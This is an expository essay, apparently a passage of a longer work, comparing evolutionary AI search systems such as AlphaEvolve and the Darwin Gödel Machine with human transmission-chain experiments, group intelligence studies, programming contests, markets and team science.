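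Suppose AlphaEvolve is used to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple program that produces a legal arrangement, and an evaluator that checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to a fitness function and notes that the user typically provides it. The system puts some of its better stored programs into a prompt that asks a language model for an improvement. The model might replace a regular grid of circles with a random start and a long series of small adjustments. The system runs the new program and the evaluator scores it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go into the store, which the next round draws on. To keep the store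 from filling up with near-copies of one program, the system can also run several separate populations, or keep the best program of each of many types.

On this problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.635. Its most famous result is also a small improvement on an old record. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Mathematicians had been working on matrix multiplication for more than fifty years, so even small gains can be hard to get.

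It is less clear how much of the success came from the evolutionary loop. *ImprovEvolve* also mentions researchers who rewrote several geometry problems, including one about packing hexagons, in the standard form that general-purpose optimisation software accepts. That software then matched or beat the best known results without evolving any programs. Some of the earlier records on those problems may have stood mainly because few people had tried hard to beat them. The success also doesn't depend on anything unique to DeepMind's system, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that equals or exceeds AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

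*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes an even simpler system, a single Python script that stores only the best program so far, not a population, and uses a language model to suggest one change at a time. The paper reports that, for $28, the system broke ten records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. But it started from respectable numerical software, which people had written to try many starting arrangements and improve each one. People also supplied the list of records to beat and an independent program to check each claim. So at least for packing circles, it seems that a good starting program, a strict check and a capable model can be enough without a large population.

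Campbell's term "blind variation" fits these systems poorly. The model was trained on much of what people have written about algorithms, so it can favor changes that might help. The search usually doesn't update the model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the language model unchanged, with systems that train the model on the problem. AlphaEvolve's discoveries accumulate in its stored programs. The model supplies general knowledge that came from people, and the evaluator tests which ideas work on the particular problem. These systems are closer to Turing's proposed experimenter, who would think of a likely improvement and then test it, than to natural selection.

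### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same loop to the program that writes the changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version would be better. Practical software cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an archive that starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks agents from the archive and has each one edit its own code. The resulting agents try programming problems, and those that still work join the archive. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark, Polyglot.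 The SWE-bench score may be slightly inflated, because the system used problems from the same benchmark to choose which agents to keep.

The agents improved only what surrounded their language model, such as the tools for viewing and editing files. The model itself stayed as its makers had trained it. People also set the rules for keeping agents in the archive and choosing parents, and the machine couldn't change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying agents can also be edited.

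The archive serves the same purpose as the slack in Avida. It keeps agents with mediocre scores available in case one of their descendants turns out well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley and his idea of a clade, a common ancestor with all its descendants. The machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole clade does at producing better agents, because the agent that scores best today may not be the best one to modify. By this measure, the Avida mutation that crippled its program one step before EQU would have been rated as a good one.

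### Choosing what to score

Thompson later probed his circuit to find out how it worked. It could tell a long pulse from a short one, but he could detect no activity in it during the pulse. Yet the output showed the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second of its end. A few cells with no wired path to the output still affected its reliability, apparently because they sat next to wires where tiny delays mattered. Simulations of the circuit failed, and so did a copy built from separate chips. Thompson suspected that some part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse, but he couldn't confirm this, so he couldn't say how the circuit his own experiment had produced measured time.

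Ignorance like this is a normal result of selection, which depends only on what a thing does, so its products can rely on effects that an engineer would exclude to keep the design understandable. Somebody who can't explain a product has to test it in every condition where it might be used. Programs written by language models are easier to inspect because they are ordinary code, but a person who can follow every line may still not see why the program's method beats the alternatives.

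The makers did have to understand the score. Thompson's first attempts scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0, and they failed. Like the 20-digit string that scores only when it is complete, that test gave no credit for getting closer. He succeeded once the score measured the average voltage, so that even a slight difference between the tones counted. The Zarankiewicz problem, which asks how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern, suits an evolutionary search for the same reason, since a program can count the ones in a legal grid and each additional 1 is an improvement. The question of whether a conjecture is true provides no such gradual score until somebody finds a way to turn it into a quantity.

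Even a graded score can lead the search into a dead end. In Thompson's experiment, circuits that connected the input straight to the output got a small score because his equipment measured the two tones slightly differently. The population got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson had to adjust two constants in the scoring formula, to several decimal places, so that a plain wire would score zero. He caught this flaw himself, but other products of selection have exploited scoring mistakes that nobody had noticed.

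The antenna's score contains more engineering than Thompson's. Linden and colleagues set a target strength for every five degrees from straight up to the horizon, and tripled the penalty for any further shortfall once the signal fell below an acceptable minimum. At the transmitting frequency, they gave the direction 70 degrees from vertical twenty times the weight of the horizon. They also penalised uneven coverage around the compass, because the satellites would spin at 40 revolutions a minute. Writing that score required a lot of knowledge of antennas and the mission, even though the score didn't specify how to bend the wire.

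Language models haven't removed this work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that specialists spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw the first results.

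## Controlled experiments on groups and chains of people

Moravec credited human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Psychologists can imitate this process on a small scale with transmission chains, in which each participant starts from what the previous one passed on, as successive generations of toolmakers do. Other experiments put people in a group and measure what they achieve together.

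In both designs the maker is a collection of people, and it matters which of them we compare the result with. A committee can do better than its average member but worse than its best member would have done alone. A group has done something that no member could have done alone only if it beats its best member.

### Three laboratories and one wheel

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment from the Catholic University of Lille in which people tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

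The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how much of a push it gets at the start. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin. Setting the top and right-hand weights further out than the other two puts the wheel off balance in the direction of travel, so their fall gives it an initial push. Moving them outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best setting is a compromise.

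After the five tries, each participant predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. In the fourteen chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the average speed on a participant's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing nearly three quarters of the gap to the maximum of about 154. The average score on the ten questions went from 4.60 to 4.47. People at the end of a chain therefore built faster wheels than people at the start, but apparently didn't understand them any better.

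People in another 14 chains also passed on a short written theory of what makes the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 18 received one that covered neither. Those who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, probably because they mainly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

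A team at Lyon led by the psychologist François Osiurak suspected that the Lille test had hidden a real gain in understanding. One member explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the test offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. Participants who assumed that each answer would be right equally often would choose it about a third of the time, whatever they knew. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. They found that understanding rose along with speed.

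The Lyon objection explains well why the Lille participants scored so low, averaging less than the five out of ten expected from tossing a coin between the two wheels. The objection explains less well why scores didn't rise, because if everyone wasted a third of their answers, a real gain would shrink by a third but not vanish. The Lille study could still have missed a small gain. It estimated a change of −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with a gain of one point over the four steps from the first generation to the fifth.

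In a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. Performance and understanding again rose together, and the designs grew more alike along the chains. Participants couldn't have restored information they never received by copying alone, so they probably worked out for themselves what a good design looks like.

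*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. In six chains, the experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked. In another six, people passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference. Speed rose by about 0.87 metres per hour with each try, or about 21 metres per hour over a whole chain. Wheels in all three cities came close to the maximum by the fourth generation, but the maximum was 154 metres per hour in Lille, 210 in Gothenburg and 230 in Lyon, so the raw speeds are not comparable.

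Scores on the Gothenburg comparison test rose only slightly and did not correlate with wheel speed. The written theories did improve, by about 0.39 points per generation on a four-point scale over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the comparison test was flawed from the start, because people who have practised building wheels have to analyse pictures of them instead. They also argue that the task records only what people do, so it can't isolate the thinking behind their actions.

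The same results could support the Lille team's position. People who can build a fast wheel but can't pick the faster of two have learned something, but not a general understanding of wheels. The improvement in theories is also weaker evidence than it seems, because participants in every Gothenburg chain passed their theories on. A participant could copy a decent theory and add a small correction, and the theory would improve along the chain in much the same way as the wheel.

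The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The Lille team never claimed that reasoning plays no part, and pointed out that participants sped up the search by favouring sensible settings, with the wheel either balanced or heavier towards the upper right. The Lyon team's position does not require anyone to have worked out all the physics. Chains in Lille reached fast wheels when hardly anyone in them could state both principles, so some insight and some retention of lucky tries seem to have been enough.

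### How far the wheel resembles real technology

The Lille team considered its wheel a conservative test, since people who can't work out a device with two relevant variables are unlikely to work out a bow, which has many more. That seems right for understanding, but extra variables also make it harder to improve something by trial and error, and 25 tries on a wheel are little evidence about whether trial and error would improve a bow.

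Participants couldn't invent anything. They moved four sliders on a screen and an experimenter adjusted the real wheel to match. Some participants in Gothenburg were surprised to learn that there was a physical wheel in front of them. A bow hunter, by contrast, has handled wood and string for years and depends on the bow for food. Högberg and colleagues therefore doubt that the task is a good model of how early technology developed.

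The track also stayed the same in the Lille and Gothenburg experiments, which makes understanding look less useful than it is. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, argue that innovation became fast once people adopted techniques because they came with convincing reasons, not just because they seemed to work. In one of their examples, a teacher shows a novice how to gut a fish through a small hole in the neck. Unless the teacher states a rule, the novice can't tell whether the method is good for just this fish, for all flounder or for flatfish in general. Similarly, a participant who inherits a fast wheel doesn't know whether the same setting would be good on a steeper track. Someone who knows why the wheel is fast might be able to work that out without starting again.

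### Chains compared with people working alone

In the Lille and Gothenburg experiments, the fifth member of a chain did better than the first. But the first had made only five tries, and nobody worked alone for the 25 tries that a whole chain made, so the experiments don't show that five people do better than one person given as many tries.

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, compared chains of people with people working alone. Participants had five minutes to build a basket from everyday materials, and the goal was to carry as much rice as possible. There were 30 chains of six people, and ten other people worked alone and built six baskets each, so each of them had as much building time as a whole chain. The weight of rice carried rose at a similar rate for the chains and the lone builders. The last basket carried more than the first for all ten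 lone builders and for 23 of the 30 chains.

The ten chains in which earlier builders could advise the next one did better in some respects. Excluding the first basket in each series, one of their 50 baskets broke, compared with 15 of the 50 from lone builders. These chains also made six of the experiment's ten best final baskets. Overall, a chain generally did about as well as one person with the same total time, and teaching gave it an advantage, mainly in sturdiness.

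Giving a lone learner as much total time as a whole chain or group may not make the comparison fair. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, point out that a lone learner can remember every failure, whereas the next person in a chain usually receives only part of what the last one tried and has to spend time absorbing it. Lone learners also get faster with practice, though they may get bored. In some experiments, chains or groups outperformed the best lone learner, but the lone learner typically had only as much time as one member.

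Their own experiment randomly assigned 570 people to work in chains, in groups or alone on a computer task in which players combine materials into tools and use the tools to make totem poles. Scores rose along the chains and were higher in larger groups. Derex and colleagues add that because sessions last less than an hour, experiments can't test the strongest claim about culture, that it produces things no one could invent alone in a lifetime. They are right, so the evidence for that claim has to come from longer records, such as those of programming contests and science.

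People also use other people's work selectively. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022), 120 people designed arrowheads on a computer and learned how many calories each design would yield, up to 1,000. In the second of three rounds, those who worked alone averaged 626 calories. Those who could also see designs better than their own averaged 822. Those who could see only worse designs averaged 638, not significantly more than those who worked alone, although they studied these designs for as long as those shown better designs studied theirs. In a simulation, artificial players with a simple rule for avoiding other players' mistakes did gain from seeing worse designs in the third round, so the designs contained information that people didn't manage to use.

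### How a majority can beat its best member

Copying a better arrowhead brings a person up to the level of the best design on show, but no further. Pooling judgments can take a group past all its members, even if none of them learns anything. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two answers, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

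P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right.

If *p* is 0.6, three voters reach the right answer with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Eleven voters are right about 75% of the time, and 101 voters about 98%. An average of about 61 of the 101 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about five, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls roughly two standard deviations below average. Since every voter here is equally good, the majority beats the best member as well as the average one. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

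The gain depends heavily on the voters making different mistakes. Suppose half the questions are straightforward and half are misleading, and each voter gets 80% of the first kind right but only 40% of the second. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, and voters still err independently on any given question. But the majority of 101 voters gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and only about 2% of the misleading ones, which makes about 51% overall. The group now does worse than any one of its members, and adding voters would only bring its score closer to 50%. Voters who have all read the same textbook can easily share errors in this way.

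A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member when abilities differ. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right about 79% of the time, well above the average member's 66% but below the expert's 90%. The most accurate weighting gives the expert more weight than the other four together, so this group does best by following the expert. To do that, it has to know who the expert is, and real groups often don't.

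### The general factor of group intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups by measuring their collective intelligence, the ability of a group as a whole to solve problems. The 699 participants worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

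In the first study, of 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. If there were five tasks and every pair had the same correlation *r*, the share would be (1 + 4*r*)/5, so 43% corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.29. The factor also predicted how well the groups later played checkers against a computer. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher on this factor when their members took roughly equal turns to speak and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Many readers concluded that how people work together matters more than how clever they are.

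Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson objected in 2017 that the factor might be a statistical artefact. A few groups that make little effort, and so do badly at everything, can make unrelated tasks look related. Suppose scores on five tasks are unrelated, except that one group in eight doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on all of them. Every pair of tasks will then have a correlation of about 0.30, and a single factor will account for about 44% of the variation. Woolley's figure of 43% is therefore not much evidence of a general ability until researchers have ruled out differences in effort, although this example doesn't prove that idle groups produced her result.

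Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed that the link with individual intelligence is weak. In three studies with 312 people, also published in 2017, they found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and no evidence that turn-taking mattered. They tested far fewer groups than Woolley did, so the exact percentage is not very reliable.

In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group collaborated predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. This largely answers the worry that the original result came from too few groups. It answers Credé and Howardson's criticism less well, because pooling studies doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

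Even if the collective intelligence factor is real, it doesn't show that groups beat their best members. Correlations depend on how groups score relative to one another, not on how well they do. If every group lost ten points on every task because its members got in one another's way, the correlations and the factor would stay the same. A group could score highest on collective intelligence and still do worse than its cleverest member alone.

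In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues compared groups with individuals on a code-breaking problem in which ten letters stand for the ten digits. The solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and learns the answer in letters. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer tries than the best of the same number of people working separately, while pairs only matched the better of two individuals. So groups can beat their best member, at least on this problem, which suits them well because a member with a good idea can prove to the others that it works. When nobody can demonstrate who is right, a group may not recognise its best answer.

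### Teams of AI agents with a fixed budget

A group of people usually has more working hours than one person, which makes the two hard to compare. With AI agents, researchers can remove that advantage by giving one agent the whole team's budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and total text budget. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and form of organisation.

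The results depended strongly on the task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. In web research, the best form of team scored about 9% higher. But in a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Financial analysis divides into parts, such as revenue and costs, that different agents can investigate at the same time. In the planning task, each step changes what the next one should be, so a team uses much of its budget to keep its members informed.

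This is a stricter test than beating the team's best member, because the single agent had the whole budget and a best member normally has only its own share. On the financial task, organising the work better produced a gain that more thinking by one agent did not.

The agents in a team often run on the same model, so they are likely to make the same errors, and Condorcet's arithmetic would overstate how much voting helps them. A majority vote among one model's own answers can still help, but checking one another's work mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew about 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only about fourfold in teams with a coordinator.

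They also found that teams tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could already solve about 45% of a task's problems. They estimated this threshold with a statistical model that explained only about half the variation in results from AI models available in 2025. The threshold could have moved in either direction since then, because a stronger single agent leaves a team less to add, but stronger agents may also be better at dividing up work.

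## Records of contests, firms, markets and science

An hour in a laboratory is too short to show what many people can build up over time. MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, kept a longer record through contests it ran between 1998 and 2012. In each contest, it set a problem and took solutions for a week. A computer scored each entry, and the score, code and author's username then became public. Anyone could copy the leading entry, change a line and submit the result. Prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mainly for reputation.

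The problems resembled the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of towns. No known method is sure to find the best answer to a large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, but a computer can easily score any proposed answer. The organisers could therefore recognise a good solution without already having one.

### Nineteen programming contests

Miu, Gulley and colleagues analysed 47,967 entries to 19 online programming contests, each with about 120 participants (*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, 2018). On average, the best entry at the end of a contest scored 40 times better than the first entry. Only about 6% of entries improved on the best entry so far.

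The figure of 40 doesn't measure the advantage of working together. A good programmer working alone for a week would also have improved a great deal on the first entry, and the contests include no such programmer for comparison. The score rewarded speed and simple code as well as good answers, so a contestant could take the lead by making someone else's method run faster.

Most people copied the leader. Half of all entries were more than 0.9 similar to the current best entry, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on shared lines of code, and only 3.8% consisted mostly of new lines. Miu and colleagues call a small change to the leading entry a tweak and a very different solution a leap. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead.

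On average, a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as a successful tweak. Since there were 16 successful tweaks for each successful leap, the tweaks together account for roughly 60% of the improvement. Counting failures as zero, the average attempted leap brought the group between 1.4 and 2 times as much improvement as the average attempted tweak. These figures are rough because the gains varied enormously, but they suggest why a group might want more leaps than its members choose to make. A failed entry did not set back the other contestants, but it used up part of its author's short week.

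As people copied the leader, the variety of code fell by about 14% with each additional tenth of a contest's entries. Miu and colleagues warn that a group may keep refining an inferior solution because it has already put so much work into it, while a better idea that doesn't take the lead at once gets little attention. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is meant to prevent this. In the contests, only the people who refused to copy played a similar role.

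An entry typically took its lines from about three recent entries. Those entries had copied from others, so its lines originally came from 49 entries on average. Successful entries combined code from 19 contestants on average. No contestant had to collect the ideas of 19 people, because most of the combining had already happened in the entry they copied. The count probably overstates the number of ideas, because anyone who renamed a variable would have created a new line and been counted as a source.

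In a follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) examined which contestants were responsible for the progress. They found that 22% of participants took the lead at least once. People who always submitted something very different from the leading entry hardly ever took the lead, and people who only made close copies rarely did. The most successful contestants usually stayed near the leading entry but sometimes tried something quite different.

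This pattern may come partly from how much people submitted. Contestants who took the lead made about ten times as many entries as the others, and more entries give a person more chances to lead and usually cover a wider range. The main statistical model didn't include the number of entries. A second model predicted each person's average score instead, which extra attempts don't automatically raise, and Miu and colleagues report that it confirmed the result.

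They also found that contestants copied people with a reputation. Entries by someone who had led another contest influenced later code more than the entries' scores explained. This is odd in a contest that published every score, and it could slow progress if contestants overlook good work by unknown people.

### Kasparov against the World

A bad entry in a MATLAB contest did not harm the next entry, but the thousands of people who played chess against Garry Kasparov in 1999 had to agree on each move and couldn't take it back.

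Kasparov, then world champion, played White on Microsoft's website against the World, a team of online voters. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a reply to his latest move. According to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), voters had 24 hours to choose a coach's move or one of their own, and the move with the most votes was played. Microsoft (1999) later reported that more than 58,000 people had voted at some point in the four months. Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51% of the voters chose to resign.

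The vote filtered out bad moves better than one might expect, given that 2.4% of the votes on one occasion were for illegal moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so if half the voters choose at random, they give each move less than 2% of the vote. If the other half divide their votes between two sensible moves, one of those will win easily. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this doesn't require a majority, but the informed voters still have to know which of the sensible moves is better.

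For that, the World team relied mainly on Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the coaches. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* describes how she read the game's bulletin board, corresponded with stronger players, and published a tree of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for each. On move 10 she proposed a new idea that Kasparov called a great move. The World followed her recommendation on every move from then until move 50. Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning and had put more energy into this game than into any other. An earlier World team without this kind of coordination had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, a former champion.

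Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's ability. A chess player commenting on his essay objects that a few strong players did nearly all the work and the rest followed. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, partly support the commenter. They estimate that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions, and that 10 to 20 people formed the core of the bulletin board's analysts.

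The commenter also points out that slow games shrink the gap between players, since anyone can look up openings and try out moves on a board. He puts Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, which would normally give her 9% to 15% of the points against him. Nobody knows how she would have done alone with a day for each move. Kasparov's victory doesn't show that the World failed to surpass its members, because he wasn't one of them. Testing that would require a game between Kasparov and the strongest player on the World's side under the same conditions, which was never played.

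The way the World lost shows the problems of coordination more clearly. On move 51, most of the organised team wanted a king move, but an inferior pawn move narrowly won the vote. Some people claimed to have rigged it by voting many times. Microsoft said this was impossible, until one participant single-handedly produced 5% of the vote for another move. On move 52, two other coaches supported a different move from Krush's, and theirs narrowly won. Later analysis suggests that the World could still have drawn on move 54, but it chose a losing pawn move.

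On move 58, Microsoft failed to send Kasparov's move to Krush in time, and her reply arrived when nobody was available to post it. The voters chose a move that the analysts on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. The position was already lost in theory, so the failure probably only shortened the game. Angry team members then voted to give away their queen, and Microsoft threw out that vote because of ballot stuffing.

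At move 58 the World had the knowledge to avoid the quick loss but no reliable way to get it to the voters. In a MATLAB contest, an unknown programmer with a better entry didn't have to persuade anybody, because the computer's score put the entry in the lead. A chess player with a better move had 24 hours to persuade the voters, often against recommendations from better-known players.

### Prices and dispersed knowledge

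The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use knowledge they don't have. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) illustrates the argument with car batteries. A battery manufacturer needs to know the price of lithium but not how to mine it, and a car manufacturer needs to know only the price of the batteries.

Suppose lithium costs $20 a kilogram, and one firm could save a kilogram by spending $24 on a different design, while another would have to spend $45. At that price, neither firm changes its design. Then a mine floods and the price rises to $30. The first firm changes its design and the second pays the higher price, so the remaining lithium goes where it is most expensive to replace. This can happen without anyone knowing both firms' costs or either firm hearing about the mine.

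No one person could do this calculation for a whole economy, so a market can allocate materials in a way that none of its members could alone. But a price reflects only what buyers will pay and sellers will accept. If the mine poisons a river and nobody charges it for the damage, the price doesn't include that damage. Nor does it reflect what people want but can't pay for. Engineers can learn from prices that saving lithium has become worthwhile, but someone still has to design the new battery.

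### Population size and the collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a population that shares its knowledge a "collective brain". On his view, inventions depend less on exceptional individuals than on how many people there are and how well they are connected. He proposed a simple model in 2004. Everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few lucky copies turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

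Δ = β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α,

where *N* is the number of people, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. If *N* is too small, the lucky copies are too rare to make up for the losses and the skill decays.

The necessary population depends heavily on how hard the skill is to copy. If α is 8 times β, about 1,700 people can maintain it. If α is 10 times β, it takes about 12,400. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, so in this model they would have kept the easier skill and lost the harder one. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from Australia some ten thousand years earlier, no longer made the bone tools their ancestors had made.

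Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on fishing tools from ten societies in Oceania. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, from 13 among the 1,100 people of Malekula to 71 among Hawaii's 275,000. But Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22 kinds, more than the 19 in the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people. Ten societies is a very small sample, and the cause could also run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people.

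Mark Collard and colleagues found that population size had no clear effect on the toolkits of hunter-gatherers, which were more elaborate where the food supply was riskier, but that it did have an effect among farmers and herders. In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Collard and two others also criticized the model, arguing that people mostly learn from their parents and neighbours, and that few can find the best toolmaker in the whole population. If each person can choose among only 20 teachers, adding thousands of strangers to the population helps much less. Critics of the Tasmanian case suggest that people there may have dropped tools they no longer needed.

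Population size probably matters for skills that are hard to copy, but these records can't show how much. The MATLAB contests avoided the problem Henrich describes, because a computer copies code perfectly. Contestants could use a method without being able to reproduce it by hand or even understand it.

### Teams in science

Scientists also keep long records of the work they build on. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined about 20 million papers and 2 million patents and found that teams had increasingly replaced people working alone. By the end of the period they studied, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

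Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and good scientists may join teams because teams have the money and equipment. But some results need more than one person. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors, and no physicist could have built and run the particle accelerator it relied on alone.

In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often produced work that later authors cited instead of the earlier work it built on. This resembles the division between tweaks and leaps in the programming contests. It also suggests that a scientific community may need people who work in small groups or alone, and would lose something if everybody joined one large team.

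### Intel's chips and Intel's engineers

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip company Intel as a superintelligence that was already improving itself. Intel's engineers use computers to design its next chips. Those chips go into faster computers, which can run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Naam argued that this loop had not produced runaway growth. Intel kept growing, but its percentage growth slowed, as it usually does in large companies.

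One reason is that faster computers speed up only part of the work. If computers do half the work of designing a chip and become ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast computers would at most double the speed until engineers handed over more of their half. Vinding adds that if programmers or designers stopped being the bottleneck, something else, such as energy or manufacturing, would soon become the bottleneck.

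Progress also got harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Those researchers had far better computers than their predecessors, so better chips were helping people design the next ones, but most of the benefit went into keeping up the old pace.

Intel also sold its chips to everyone, including its competitors, so the improvement loop involved the whole industry. Despite this loop, Intel lost its manufacturing lead to the Taiwanese company TSMC within a decade of Naam's article.

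A small group that kept its tools to itself might do better. Robin Hanson considers such a case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart led a team that planned to build computer tools and use them to build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson thinks that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input; a better mouse saves a programmer some time without improving her skill.

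Intel's loop is still a counterexample to the simplest ceiling claim. Its engineers repeatedly used one generation of chips to design a better one, then used the better chips for the next design. The engineers themselves did not improve in the same way, because Intel could hire more of them and train them but couldn't give them faster brains.

### Whether a corporation is a superintelligence

Naam says that superhuman intelligences are already all around us, in the form of people collaborating with the help of software and shared stores of knowledge. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who are often grouped with him, agree only in part. They regard markets, bureaucracies and democracies as systems that process information on a scale no person can grasp, but Farrell says of these systems, and of language models, that "none are actually intelligent". In *AI as Social Technology*, both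 deny that such systems have intentions. Shalizi notes in *On Shoggothim* (2023) that markets, corporations and states run on human beings. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong calls such institutions "slow-AI" systems but makes clear that he doesn't mean AI in the usual sense.

A bureaucracy can handle millions of cases by discarding most of the information about each one. A tax office sorts households into a few categories and can then apply the same rules to millions of them, although no official knows more than a handful. This simplification also causes the office's typical mistakes, because a household that fits no category is still put into one. The office can tax a country better than any clerk could, but it may judge a particular family worse than a neighbour would.

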